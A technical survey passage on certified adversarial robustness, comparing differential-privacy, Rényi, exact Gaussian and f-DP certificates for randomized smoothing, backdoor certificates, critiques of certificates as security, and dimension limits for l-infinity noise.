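$$\frac{\Pr[M(x')=r]}{\Pr[M(x)=r]}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{\Pr[M(x')=r']}{\Pr[M(x)=r']} .$$

Differential privacy limits how far each probability can move. Bounded range limits how far two probabilities can move relative to each other. To prove it for the exponential mechanism, take the logarithm of the ratio for one outcome:

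$$\ln\frac{\Pr[M(x')=r]}{\Pr[M(x)=r]}=\frac{\varepsilon\,\bigl(u(x',r)-u(x,r)\bigr)}{2\Delta}+\ln\frac{N_x}{N_{x'}} .$$

The last term contains only the normalisers, so it is the same for every outcome. The term before it lies between −ε/2 and ε/2. All the logarithms therefore lie in an interval of width ε, as the definition requires.

When one person switched their vote from the first candidate to the second, with ε = 1, the first candidate's probability fell by a factor of 1.46 and the second's rose by a factor of 1.86. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore changed by a factor of 1.46 × 1.86, which is e up to rounding and the most that bounded range allows. Differential privacy alone would have allowed a factor of e².

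Bounded range implies ordinary differential privacy with the same ε. Rogers and Steinke (2021) give a short proof in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*. Probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all rise or all fall when the input changes. The interval containing the logarithms of the probability ratios must therefore include zero, and if its width is ε, no logarithm can be further than ε from zero. Conversely, an ε-private procedure has logarithms between −ε and ε, so its range may be as wide as 2ε. Randomised response reaches this maximum, since a change in the true answer multiplies the probability of one reply by e^ε and divides the probability of the other by e^ε.

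To get a certificate from bounded range, let t be the lower end of the interval for a particular attack. On the attacked text, the top class's average is at least e^t·s₁, and every rival's is at most e^(t+ε)·s₂. The factor e^t cancels, which leaves the condition s₁ > e^ε·s₂. PixelDP's condition with δ = 0 follows in the same way from a range of 2ε. Bounded range improves the certificate only for mechanisms like the exponential one, and not for Laplace noise, which has a range of 2ε.

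For two classes, part of the improvement does not require bounded range. Because the scores add up to 1, it is enough to keep the rival class's average score below one half. With ε = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.731 to 0.697 under ordinary differential privacy, while bounded range lowers it to 0.622.

Dong and colleagues also suggest dividing by the range of the score instead of by 2Δ. The range is the difference between the largest and smallest changes in any candidate's score between two inputs, counting a fall as negative. It is never more than 2Δ, and for a monotone score such as a vote count it is only Δ, which explains the smaller divisor for monotone scores. The divisor does not shrink for WordDP's score, because in a shared set both inputs are themselves candidates. If their class scores are a distance d apart, moving from one input to the other lowers the first one's u by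 1 − e^(−d) and raises the second one's by the same amount, so the range is always the full 2Δ.

### Uniform sampling over a shared set

The condition s₁ > e^ε·s₂ gets easier to meet as ε falls. At ε = 0, every weight is 1 and any lead is enough. WordDP then averages the base classifier's scores over the whole candidate set. If the set is shared, that average is the same for every text in it. The prediction therefore stays the same whichever permitted version the attacker submits, and the certificate needs no privacy theory. *SAFER* reaches the same result with a different certificate, which subtracts from the top class's share an amount that depends on how little two texts' candidates overlap and is zero when the sets coincide.

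The weights make WordDP's prediction depend on the exact text. They favour candidates that the base classifier scores similarly to the input. This usually helps on a clean text, because the base classifier is usually right about clean texts. On an attacked text, the base classifier may be wrong about the input, and the weights then favour candidates with the same wrong label. The certificate requires a larger lead to account for that risk.

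In the four-sentence example, the weights at ε = 0.5 raise the average for "positive" only slightly, from 0.838 under uniform sampling to 0.843. But they also raise the average that "positive" needs for a certificate from just over 0.5 to 0.622, or to 0.731 under WordDP's own condition.

The weights also cannot improve any certified prediction. Suppose uniform sampling predicts B and the weights change the prediction to A. No weight is more than e^(ε/2) times any other, so A's weighted result is less than e^(ε/2) times B's, which is short of the required e^ε. A text whose label depends on the weights can therefore never be certified, so the weights can raise accuracy only on uncertified texts. Every text certified with the weights would also be certified with uniform sampling, with the same label. Leaving sampling error aside, uniform sampling over a shared set therefore has a certified accuracy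 at least as high as WordDP's at any ε.

Sharing a candidate set can also make the label wrong, as the ten-word text shows. With L = 10, the candidate set contains all 1,024 versions, and the base classifier labels 11 of them A and the other 1,013 B. WordDP now labels every version B, including the clean text, and certifies that label with a large margin. If A was the right label, raising L from 1 to 10 made the certificate valid but the label wrong.

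### Certified accuracy that rises with L

On AG News, WordDP's certified accuracy mostly rose with L, and Wang's thesis reports the same trend for BERT. L sets the size of the attack that the certificate covers, and a larger attack can only make certification harder for a fixed smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy can still rise because L also sets how many words WordDP replaces at random, so each value of L gives a different smoothed classifier. The results for L = 5 and L = 40 therefore do not show how one classifier's certified accuracy changes with attack size.

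WordDP's condition depends on ε and the class averages but doesn't account for the size of the attack, so certified accuracy rises if the averages become more lopsided as L grows. This omission is legitimate when the clean and attacked texts share the same set of candidates, because the attacker gains nothing from additional replacements. When L is small, it is an error, as the ten-word example shows. A correct calculation would have to account for every candidate that the two texts don't share, and at L = 5 hardly any text of ordinary length would be certified. On short texts like those in AG News, correcting the proof would probably make the rise with L steeper, because it would remove most of the certificates at small L.

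It is still unclear why the averages would become more lopsided when WordDP replaces more words. Training is one possible reason for the LSTM, since Wang and colleagues trained it on randomly substituted texts, and a larger L would have exposed it to heavier substitution. But BERT had no such training and showed the same trend. The subject matter may also contribute. An article about football probably still looks like sports news after forty substitutions, because most synonyms of sporting words are sporting words too, whereas the verdict of a film review can depend on a few adjectives.

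## Tighter certificates from the same noise

Suppose a smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 to every pixel value, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop" and 10% "yield". PixelDP's method certifies this prediction against attacks up to an l2 distance of about 0.195. A later proof certifies it up to 0.641. The classifier, the noise and the votes are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how well each proof describes the noise. (All the radii in this example treat the vote shares as exact.)

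### What one pair of numbers leaves out

PixelDP certifies a label if the top class's score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this allows any δ below (0.9 − 0.1e^(2ε))/(1 + e^ε). The formula for Gaussian noise, solved for the attack size L, then gives

$$L=\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}},\qquad \varepsilon\le1 .$$

The user can choose ε. A small ε makes the numerator small, while a large ε requires a small δ. Cohen and colleagues point out that judging PixelDP fairly means using the best ε.

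| ε | Largest δ allowed | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

Most of the loss comes from the noise formula, which is only a convenient upper bound. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the exact δ for every ε. Let μ = L/σ be the attack size measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then

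$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi(h-k)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-h-k),\qquad h=\mu/2,\quad k=\varepsilon/\mu .$$

For an attack of size 0.195 and ε = 0.94, the exact δ is about 0.0016. The convenient formula gives 0.069, which is about 40 times too large.

Putting the exact δ into PixelDP's condition raises the radius to 0.524. The best choice is now ε = 0, where the condition becomes 0.9 > 0.1 + 2δ and δ can be almost 0.4. The exact formula gives δ(0) = 0.4 at μ ≈ 1.049, so the radius is 1.049 × 0.5 ≈ 0.524.

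That still falls short of 0.641. Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) guarantees, one for each ε, but PixelDP's condition uses only one of them to limit both how far the top class can fall and how far the runner-up can rise. A proof that uses more of what we know about the noise can give a tighter certificate.

### The Rényi bound

The first improvement replaced ε and δ with another measure of how much an attack changes the output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and an order a > 1, it is

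$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{a}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio of the two probabilities instead of capping the ratio, so a rare outcome with a large ratio adds little to the average.

The proof compares two amounts. One is the divergence that an attack can cause. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size L, this is aL²/(2σ²), and post-processing by the base classifier cannot increase it. The other is the smallest divergence that could change the winning label. The cheapest way to change it is to bring the top two classes to a tie, which takes a divergence of

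$$-\ln\left(1-p_A-p_B+2M\right),\qquad M=\left(\frac{p_A^{\,1-a}+p_B^{\,1-a}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}},$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up. As long as the first amount is smaller than the second, the label cannot change.

In the example, the best order is about a = 1.45. This gives M ≈ 0.231 and a smallest divergence of −ln 0.462 ≈ 0.772. Solving 1.45L²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.772 gives a radius of about 0.516.

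For Laplace noise of scale b, letting a grow without limit gives an l1 radius of −b ln(1 − p_A + p_B). With b = 0.25 and average scores of 0.8 and 0.1, this radius is 0.30, while PixelDP's condition gives 0.26. Treating all the classes other than "stop" as a single group gives the same gain, because it also allows ε up to ln(10/3). Li and colleagues note that this bound is tight when there are only two classes.

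In their formula, the radius grows with the gap between the two shares under random noise, so they train the base classifier with a penalty whenever its output on a noisy picture differs from its output on the clean one. They can then prove robustness to attacks by training for robustness to random noise, which is much easier to achieve.

### The exact radius for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues analyzed the worst case directly, without using privacy in the proof. Among all base classifiers that label 90% of the noisy copies of the clean picture "stop", they looked for the one that gives that label to the smallest share of noisy copies of the attacked picture.

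Let x be the clean picture and v the attack. A noisy picture z could have come from either x or x + v. The probability density of z after the attack, divided by its density before, is

$$\exp\left(\frac{v\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, and it rises steadily in that direction.

The worst base classifier answers "stop" on the points where the ratio is lowest, taking just enough of them to cover 90% of the clean picture's noisy copies. Any other region with the same clean probability leaves out some of these points and includes some with a higher ratio, so the attacked picture's noisy copies land in it at least as often. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right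 angles to the attack, with "stop" on the near side and "yield" on the far side.

Now only one dimension matters. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary is 1.28σ from the clean picture. An attack of size r moves the picture a distance r towards the boundary, and "stop" then has a share of Φ(1.28 − r/σ). That share is 81% at PixelDP's radius of 0.195 and falls to one half at r = 1.28σ = 1.28 × 0.5 ≈ 0.641.

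With more than two classes, the same argument limits the runner-up. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, and write z_A for Φ⁻¹(p_A) and z_B for Φ⁻¹(p_B). The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(z_B + r/σ), while the top class keeps at least Φ(z_A − r/σ). The certified radius is the attack size at which these two shares meet:

$$r=\sigma\cdot\frac{z_A-z_B}{2}.$$

In the example, z_A is 1.2816 and z_B is −1.2816, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.2816 ≈ 0.641. The table also shows a more confident vote, with σ = 0.5 throughout.

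| Proof | Shares 0.9 and 0.1 | Shares 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| PixelDP's condition with the exact δ | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.516 | 0.954 |
| Exact radius | 0.641 | 1.163 |

The Rényi bound and the corrected PixelDP condition are about equal for the first vote, but the Rényi bound is much better for the second. PixelDP gains little from the extra confidence because its noise formula does not allow ε above 1.

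No proof that uses only σ and the two shares can certify a larger radius, because for any attack beyond it, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed label changes. A particular classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose inputs are single numbers, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" elsewhere. At zero, "yes" has a share of about 54%, which gives a certified radius of only 0.1. But the share of "yes" is lowest at zero, so the smoothed classifier returns "yes" for every input and no attack can change its label.

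On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% at an l2 distance of 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 0.99993, for a radius of about 3.8σ. (The paper lists σ = 0.5 for the result at 2.0. That noise cannot certify more than 1.9 with 100,000 copies, so the result probably comes from the classifier with σ = 1.)

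### Keeping the whole trade-off

Privacy theory can also produce the exact radius if it uses a full description of the noise. Dong and colleagues introduced such a description, called f-differential privacy, in the same paper as the exact formula for δ.

Imagine someone who sees one noisy picture and has to guess whether it came from the clean original or the attacked one. They can raise a false alarm on a clean picture or miss an attack. A cautious guesser raises few false alarms but misses more attacks. The trade-off function f gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate α. A procedure is f-differentially private if nobody can do better than f for any pair of neighbouring inputs. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r,

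$$f(\alpha)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

We can use a classifier as the guesser by treating every label except "stop" as an alarm. On the clean picture, it raises a false alarm 10% of the time. On the attacked picture, it misses the attack whenever it returns "stop". This miss rate must be at least f(0.1), so "stop" keeps at least that share of the votes. If we instead treat only the runner-up label as an alarm, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share cannot exceed 1 − f(p_B). Lyu and colleagues combine the two bounds into a general test, in which the label is safe if f(1 − p_A) is greater than 1 − f(p_B). With the Gaussian f, this gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma used in their proof also identifies the best possible guesser.

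The trade-off function also explains where PixelDP's condition loses the rest of its radius. On a graph of miss rate against false-alarm rate, an (ε, δ) guarantee is a pair of straight lines that the miss rate cannot go below:

$$1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha).$$

With the exact δ, each line touches the Gaussian curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. For an attack of size 0.641, one of the lines for ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.273 touches the curve at a false-alarm rate of 10%. That line guarantees that "stop" keeps at least 1 − 0.273 − 2.27 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the exact answer. For the top class, PixelDP's condition uses the other line, which guarantees only (0.9 − 0.273)/2.27 ≈ 0.28. The two lines coincide at ε = 0, which is why that value was the best compromise.

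### Several random steps

The proof of Cohen and colleagues covers a single addition of noise. Differential privacy comes with rules for composition, which give the guarantee for a sequence of random steps, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. For Gaussian noise, the rule is simple. If two steps have attack sizes of μ₁ and μ₂ standard deviations, together they are as private as one step with

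$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}.$$

Two noisy copies with σ = 0.707 therefore give the same guarantee as one copy with σ = 0.5. This holds even if the first copy determines what the second one shows, so a classifier can adapt to its input without reducing the certified radius.

Several earlier defences chose the amount of noise separately for each picture. Lyu and colleagues point out that some of them had no valid proof for the whole procedure. The fault resembles WordDP's, since an attack on the picture could also change the random step meant to protect it.

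Adaptive Randomized Smoothing has two steps. The first adds noise to the picture, and a small network uses the noisy copy to produce a mask, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second multiplies the original picture by the mask and adds fresh noise. The base classifier then labels a weighted average of the two noisy copies. Because the network computes the mask from the noisy copy alone, the mask keeps the first step's privacy guarantee by post-processing.

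The mask helps against l-infinity attacks, because multiplying a pixel by a small weight also shrinks the attacker's change to it. A mask that keeps a quarter of the pixels and blanks out the rest halves the largest l2 change the attacker can make, so the second step needs only half the noise. Masking does not help against l2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

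To test this, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table gives ordinary accuracy at σ = 1.

| Width with background | One noisy step | Two steps with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 56.3% |

At a width of 96, the best of the other methods reached 41.3%. Larger backgrounds make the task harder for the one-step classifier, but they help the two-step classifier because the mask can blank out a larger share of the picture, so the second step adds less noise.

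The method also did well on photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3% for attacks that change each value by up to 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The gains on unmodified ImageNet pictures were small, with certified accuracy against attacks of l-infinity size 0.001 rising from 48.9% to 50.5% with the same noise. The method therefore seems most useful when the relevant part of a picture is small and its position varies. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 26 seconds instead of 12.

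The rule for Gaussian steps requires each step's privacy level to be fixed in advance. Shpilevskiy and colleagues use a privacy filter to relax this requirement for their diffusion model. The filter lets each step's guarantee depend on earlier results as long as the total stays below a preset limit.

### Attacks on the training data

All the certificates so far assume that the attacker changes only the input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the training data. For example, they might add pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are labelled "yield", then put a yellow square on a real stop sign. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) extends certificates to these attacks by treating the training set and the test picture as a single input. Two inputs are neighbours if their training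 sets differ in at most R examples and their test pictures lie within a fixed l2 distance.

Both parts then need randomness. The test picture gets Gaussian noise as before. For training, one option is DP-SGD, the standard method for private training. At each step, it picks a random batch of examples, limits how much any one example can influence the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Lecuyer and colleagues called this use of differential privacy completely different from theirs, but the procedure here combines the two. Each vote comes from a complete run, with a newly trained model and a new noisy copy of the picture.

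The simple composition rule does not apply here, because DP-SGD's random batches make its trade-off function non-Gaussian. The 2026 method uses the privacy profile instead, which lists the smallest δ for every ε, including negative values. It contains the same information as the trade-off function, and existing software can combine the profiles of different steps numerically. The label is safe if

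$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_A-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_B-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)>1 .$$

The first term is the lowest share that the top class can have after the attack. The second is the lowest combined share of all the classes except the runner-up. Each term has its own best ε, so this test avoids the compromise in PixelDP's condition.

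A simpler kind of training shows how the two parts combine. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into N parts and trains a separate model on each. An attacker who changes R examples can affect at most R of the models. If each vote comes from a randomly chosen model, the combined profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta(\varepsilon),$$

where δ(ε) is the profile of the noise on the test picture. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the affected models.

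Applying this to the example with σ = 0.5, shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and N = 100 gives the following radii.

| Training examples changed | Certified l2 radius for the test picture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.641 |
| 10 | 0.540 |
| 20 | 0.416 |
| 40 | 0 |

With 40 changes, the attacker can move 40% of the votes from "stop" to "yield" without touching the picture, which leaves a tie.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. For DP-SGD, the new analysis certified more predictions against altered training data than earlier work by Liu and colleagues did. It also revealed an error in that work, which did not account for how sensitivity grows with the number of changed examples. Most of the computation goes into training many models to estimate the vote shares. The DP-SGD certificate also requires R + 1 checks, one for each way of dividing the R changes into additions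 and removals.

### Certificates and security

Larger radii and wider perturbation sets do not by themselves make a deployed system secure. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if users misunderstand what the certificates cover.

Their main objection concerns pictures that an attacker has already altered. Researchers usually calculate a certificate for a clean test picture with a known label, but a deployed system receives a picture from an unknown source and certifies whatever label it assigns. If an attacker has moved the picture far enough into the wrong class, the wrong label gets a certificate too. The certificate therefore cannot show whether anyone has tampered with the picture.

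Certificates can even help an attacker, who can skip the inputs within the certified radius and search just beyond it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

An attacker can also make a change of a kind the certificate does not cover, such as rotating the picture, or a change of a covered kind that exceeds the certified radius. If the attacker changes every value in an ImageNet picture by the same amount, an l2 radius of 0.641 allows less than half a step per value on the 0-to-255 scale.

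Other objections are practical. Papers rarely compare how much computation different certification methods need, and most test on the same few datasets. The code is mostly research software. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, where rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic have broken guarantees that were correct in theory.

They also consider the reply that incomplete protection is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but think the word "guarantee" will probably make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences. They do not test this prediction, but if it is right, clearer descriptions of certificates would address much of the problem.

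A stronger reply to the objection about altered pictures is that a large enough certificate shows that no attack changed the label, even if the system doesn't know whether the picture was altered. Suppose that attackers can move a picture by at most 0.5, and that the system labels the picture it receives "yield" and certifies that label to a radius of 0.641. The original picture lies within 0.5 of the received one, so the system would have labelled it "yield" too. A wrong label can therefore get a certificate of this size only if the classifier would also have mislabelled the original.

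This reply depends entirely on the attacker staying within the limit of 0.5. Real attackers don't have to, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can easily exceed it. If the change exceeds the limit, the certificate guarantees nothing about the original picture, no matter how tight the analysis is.

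## Exponential-mechanism noise for images

The exponential mechanism can select noisy images as easily as sentences. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested it on images in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, using l-infinity attacks, which change every pixel value slightly. They found that the mechanism needs far more noise than the Gaussian method to give the same guarantee.

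### From a selection rule to noise

Let the candidates be all points in d-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel value. Score a candidate y by minus its l-infinity distance from the input x, so that nearer points score higher. With η = 1/σ and equal starting weights, the original form of the exponential mechanism picks y with density proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖∞/σ). This is the same as adding noise z = y − x with density

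$$p(z)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z\rVert_\infty}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a single pixel value, this is Laplace noise.

If an attacker changes x to x′ without changing any value by more than r, then by the triangle inequality ‖y − x‖∞ is at most ‖y − x′‖∞ + r for every y, and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. So each score changes by at most r, and each weight changes by at most a factor of e^(r/σ). As with Laplace noise, the normaliser is the same for every input, so the noise is private with ε = r/σ and δ = 0.

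If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "stop", the other labels' combined share can rise to at most 0.1e^(r/σ). This stays below one half when r is less than σ ln 5, or about 1.61σ.

No proof that uses only the vote share can certify more. Suppose the attacker raises every value by r, and the base classifier returns "yield" exactly when the largest deviation from the attacked picture is upward. By symmetry, that happens for half of the attacked picture's noisy copies. Each of these copies is exactly r further from the clean picture than from the attacked one, so the clean share of "yield" is e^(−r/σ)/2. At r = 1.61σ, the attack raises the share of "yield" from 10% to 50%, which is a tie.

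### Why the noise grows with the number of pixels

The certified radius depends only on σ and the vote share, but the size of the noise also depends on d. Let Z be the largest change that the noise makes to any value. The noise vectors with a given Z form the surface of a cube, whose area is proportional to Z^(d−1). The density of Z is therefore proportional to Z^(d−1)·e^(−Z/σ), so Z has a gamma distribution with mean dσ.

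Any one distant point is unlikely, but distant points far outnumber near ones. Doubling Z multiplies the area by 2^(d−1), and the exponential factor outweighs this growth only once Z reaches about dσ. The general bound on the mechanism's error behaves similarly. It grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is ln(k^d) = d ln k for a grid with k levels per pixel value.

Zheng and colleagues' sampling method gives another explanation. Their program first picks a cube size R from a gamma distribution, then draws each noise value uniformly between −R and R. An attack that raises every value by r moves the cube diagonally. The old and new cubes share a fraction (1 − r/(2R))^d of their volume, which stays roughly constant as d increases only if R grows in proportion to d.

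CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. If r and σ are both 1/255, one step on the usual scale, the largest change to any value averages about 12 times the range from black to white. A typical value changes by half as much. For ImageNet images, which have 150,528 values, the largest change averages 590 times the range with the same r and σ.

Limiting the candidates to valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, would not help. For a plain mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the mechanism would return almost pure noise. The normaliser would also depend on the input again.

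### The noise needed for a given guarantee

Zheng and colleagues judge a type of noise by how much of it a given guarantee requires, since more noise tends to lower accuracy. They measure the noise by the expected size of its largest value. The guarantee limits the Rényi divergence between the clean and attacked pictures, after noise is added to both, to at most ε times the divergence's order, for every order above 1. This ε is different from the one in the privacy inequality.

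An l-infinity attack of size r can have an l2 size of r√d. For Gaussian noise, this gives ε = dr²/(2σ²), so σ must be r√(d/(2ε)). The largest of d Gaussian values averages about σ√(2 ln d). Exponential noise satisfies ε = r²/(2σ²), so σ can be much smaller, but the largest value averages dσ. Zheng and colleagues also state a lower bound for all additive noise, which is r√(d/ε) up to a constant factor. The last two columns of the table use r = 1/255 and ε = 1/2.

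| Noise | Expected largest value | Excess over the lower bound | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about r√(d ln d/ε) | order √(ln d) | 0.87 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | rd/√(2ε) | order √d | 12 | 590 |

For these two datasets, √(ln d) is about 2.8 and 3.5, while √d is 55 and 388. The factor √(ln d) appears only because the measure is based on the largest value. The standard deviation of a single Gaussian value is already of the same order as the lower bound.

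The published proof of the lower bound has a gap. It uses images whose values are all 0 or r/2 and clips the noisy values to that range. After clipping, no value can be wrong by more than r/2, so the proof cannot show that the noise must be larger than r/2. A procedure that returned r/4 for every value would reveal nothing about the image and would be wrong by only r/4.

A separate proof supports the same rate for noise that does not depend on the picture. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider attacks that raise some values by r and lower the others by r. Many of these attacks are at right angles to one another, and each has l2 length r√d. The noise has to hide all of them, so it must be widely spread in many directions at once. If no permitted attack changes any outcome's probability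 by more than t, the average squared noise per value is at least

$$\frac{r^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t^2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, which links divergence to probability, gives t ≤ √(ε/2). For small ε, each value therefore needs noise of order r√(d/ε). Blum and colleagues prove a similar bound for the expected largest value.

The constant in the lower bound is much smaller than the one for Gaussian noise. Suppose a smoothed ImageNet classifier must resist changes of 8 steps per value whenever its top class leads by more than 50 percentage points. The bound requires noise of at least 0.61 times the pixel range, while Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18 times the range. The proof shows that Gaussian noise grows at the right rate, but it doesn't rule out noise that is 30 times smaller.

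### Measured radii

Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of noise with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. For the l-infinity comparison, they trained the networks on noisy pictures that an attack had altered. They evaluated the networks on 500 test pictures, using 1,000 noisy copies of each for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the l-infinity radius at which certified accuracy was between 40% and 60%, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

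| Dataset | Gaussian noise | Exponential noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.00015 | 40 |
| ImageNet | 0.0011 | 0.000007 | 157 |

The largest of these radii is only about 1.5 steps out of 255, and the exponential radius for ImageNet is less than 1/500 of a step.

The experiments used the same network designs, training method and Rényi-based certificate for both kinds of noise. The paper's text does not give the noise level for each result, so it is unclear whether the two were compared at the same amount of noise. The certificate also puts exponential noise at a small disadvantage. At vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, an exact proof would raise the exponential radius by 56% and the Gaussian radius by 24%, but this difference is far too small to close the gap between their results.

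Zheng and colleagues say that these results verify their predicted rates, but the agreement is rough. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so at equal noise the exponential radius should have fallen by a factor of 49, but it fell by a factor of 21. The Gaussian radius should have fallen by a factor of 8.5 but fell by a factor of 5.5. The datasets also differ in their classes and networks, so comparing two of them cannot establish a growth rate.

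With the exact radius of Cohen and colleagues, Gaussian noise certified 47.0% of CIFAR-10 images against l-infinity perturbations of size 2/255, while two deterministic methods certified 50.0% and 53.9%. The main advantage of Gaussian noise was that it also worked on ImageNet, where it certified 27.4% of images at 1/255.

### Noise shapes for different attacks

The exponential mechanism's poor result depends on the choice of score. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives certified radii for many kinds of noise. The table applies the paper's formulas to 3,072 values and a top share of 90%. Every kind of noise has the same average squared size per value, and the radii are in units of the square root of that average.

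| Noise | Certified l1 radius | Certified l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 0.0231 |
| Exponential, l2 distance as score | 1.28 | 0.0231 |
| Exponential, l1 distance as score (Laplace) | 1.14 | 0.0163 |
| Exponential, l-infinity distance as score | 1.39 | 0.0009 |
| Uniform in a cube | 1.39 | 0.0006 |

An exponential mechanism that scores by l2 distance matches Gaussian noise, but the privacy inequality alone, through the triangle-inequality argument, would give it an l-infinity radius of only 0.0005, about 44 times too small. In high dimensions, nearly all of this noise is almost at right angles to any given attack, so the worst-case probability ratio applies to very few noisy copies. With l-infinity distance as the score, that ratio applies to half of the attacked picture's noisy copies.

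Noise based on the l-infinity norm works well against l1 attacks. If an attacker changes one value, a cube of noise shifts parallel to one of its sides and still overlaps most of its original position, in any number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues prove that for inputs whose top class barely wins, a cube is the best shape against l1 attacks and a sphere is the best against l2 attacks. The best shape against l-infinity attacks is a complicated solid that is hard to sample from, but in high dimensions a sphere comes close.

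Their experiments support this. On ImageNet, uniform noise in a cube certified 42% of pictures at an l1 distance of 2, compared with 26% for Laplace noise. Much of the gain seems to come from training, because networks learned to classify pictures with uniform noise more accurately than pictures with Laplace noise. Against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, spherical noise did better than cubic noise.

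In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) similarly found that the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks as 1/√d for a broad class of noise with independent values, and as 1/d for uniform noise in a cube.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, were more hopeful about non-Gaussian noise and designed it to balance accuracy and robustness. One idea was to put more of the noise near the original image, but Yang and colleagues found that a sharp peak there only reduced the certified radius.

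### Ways around the dimension limit

Yang and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Zheng and colleagues' paper for proving only that the noise must be large, which is indirect evidence that certification must fail. Yang and colleagues' own theorem requires the smoothed classifier to remain useful, meaning that for any two pictures at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares. No method that uses only the vote shares can then certify an l-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. The theorem also covers noise that depends on the picture.

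The condition is fairly demanding for l-infinity distance, although the paper calls it very mild. Changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 moves an image a distance of 1, and a good classifier doesn't need to respond to that change.

This matters when the extra pixels come from higher resolution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If the width and height both double, averaging each block of four pixels halves Gaussian noise, so σ can double without hiding the scene. The l2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. With exponential noise, the l-infinity radius would still halve. The dimension problem is therefore less severe for sharper pictures of the same scene than for pictures with more independent detail.

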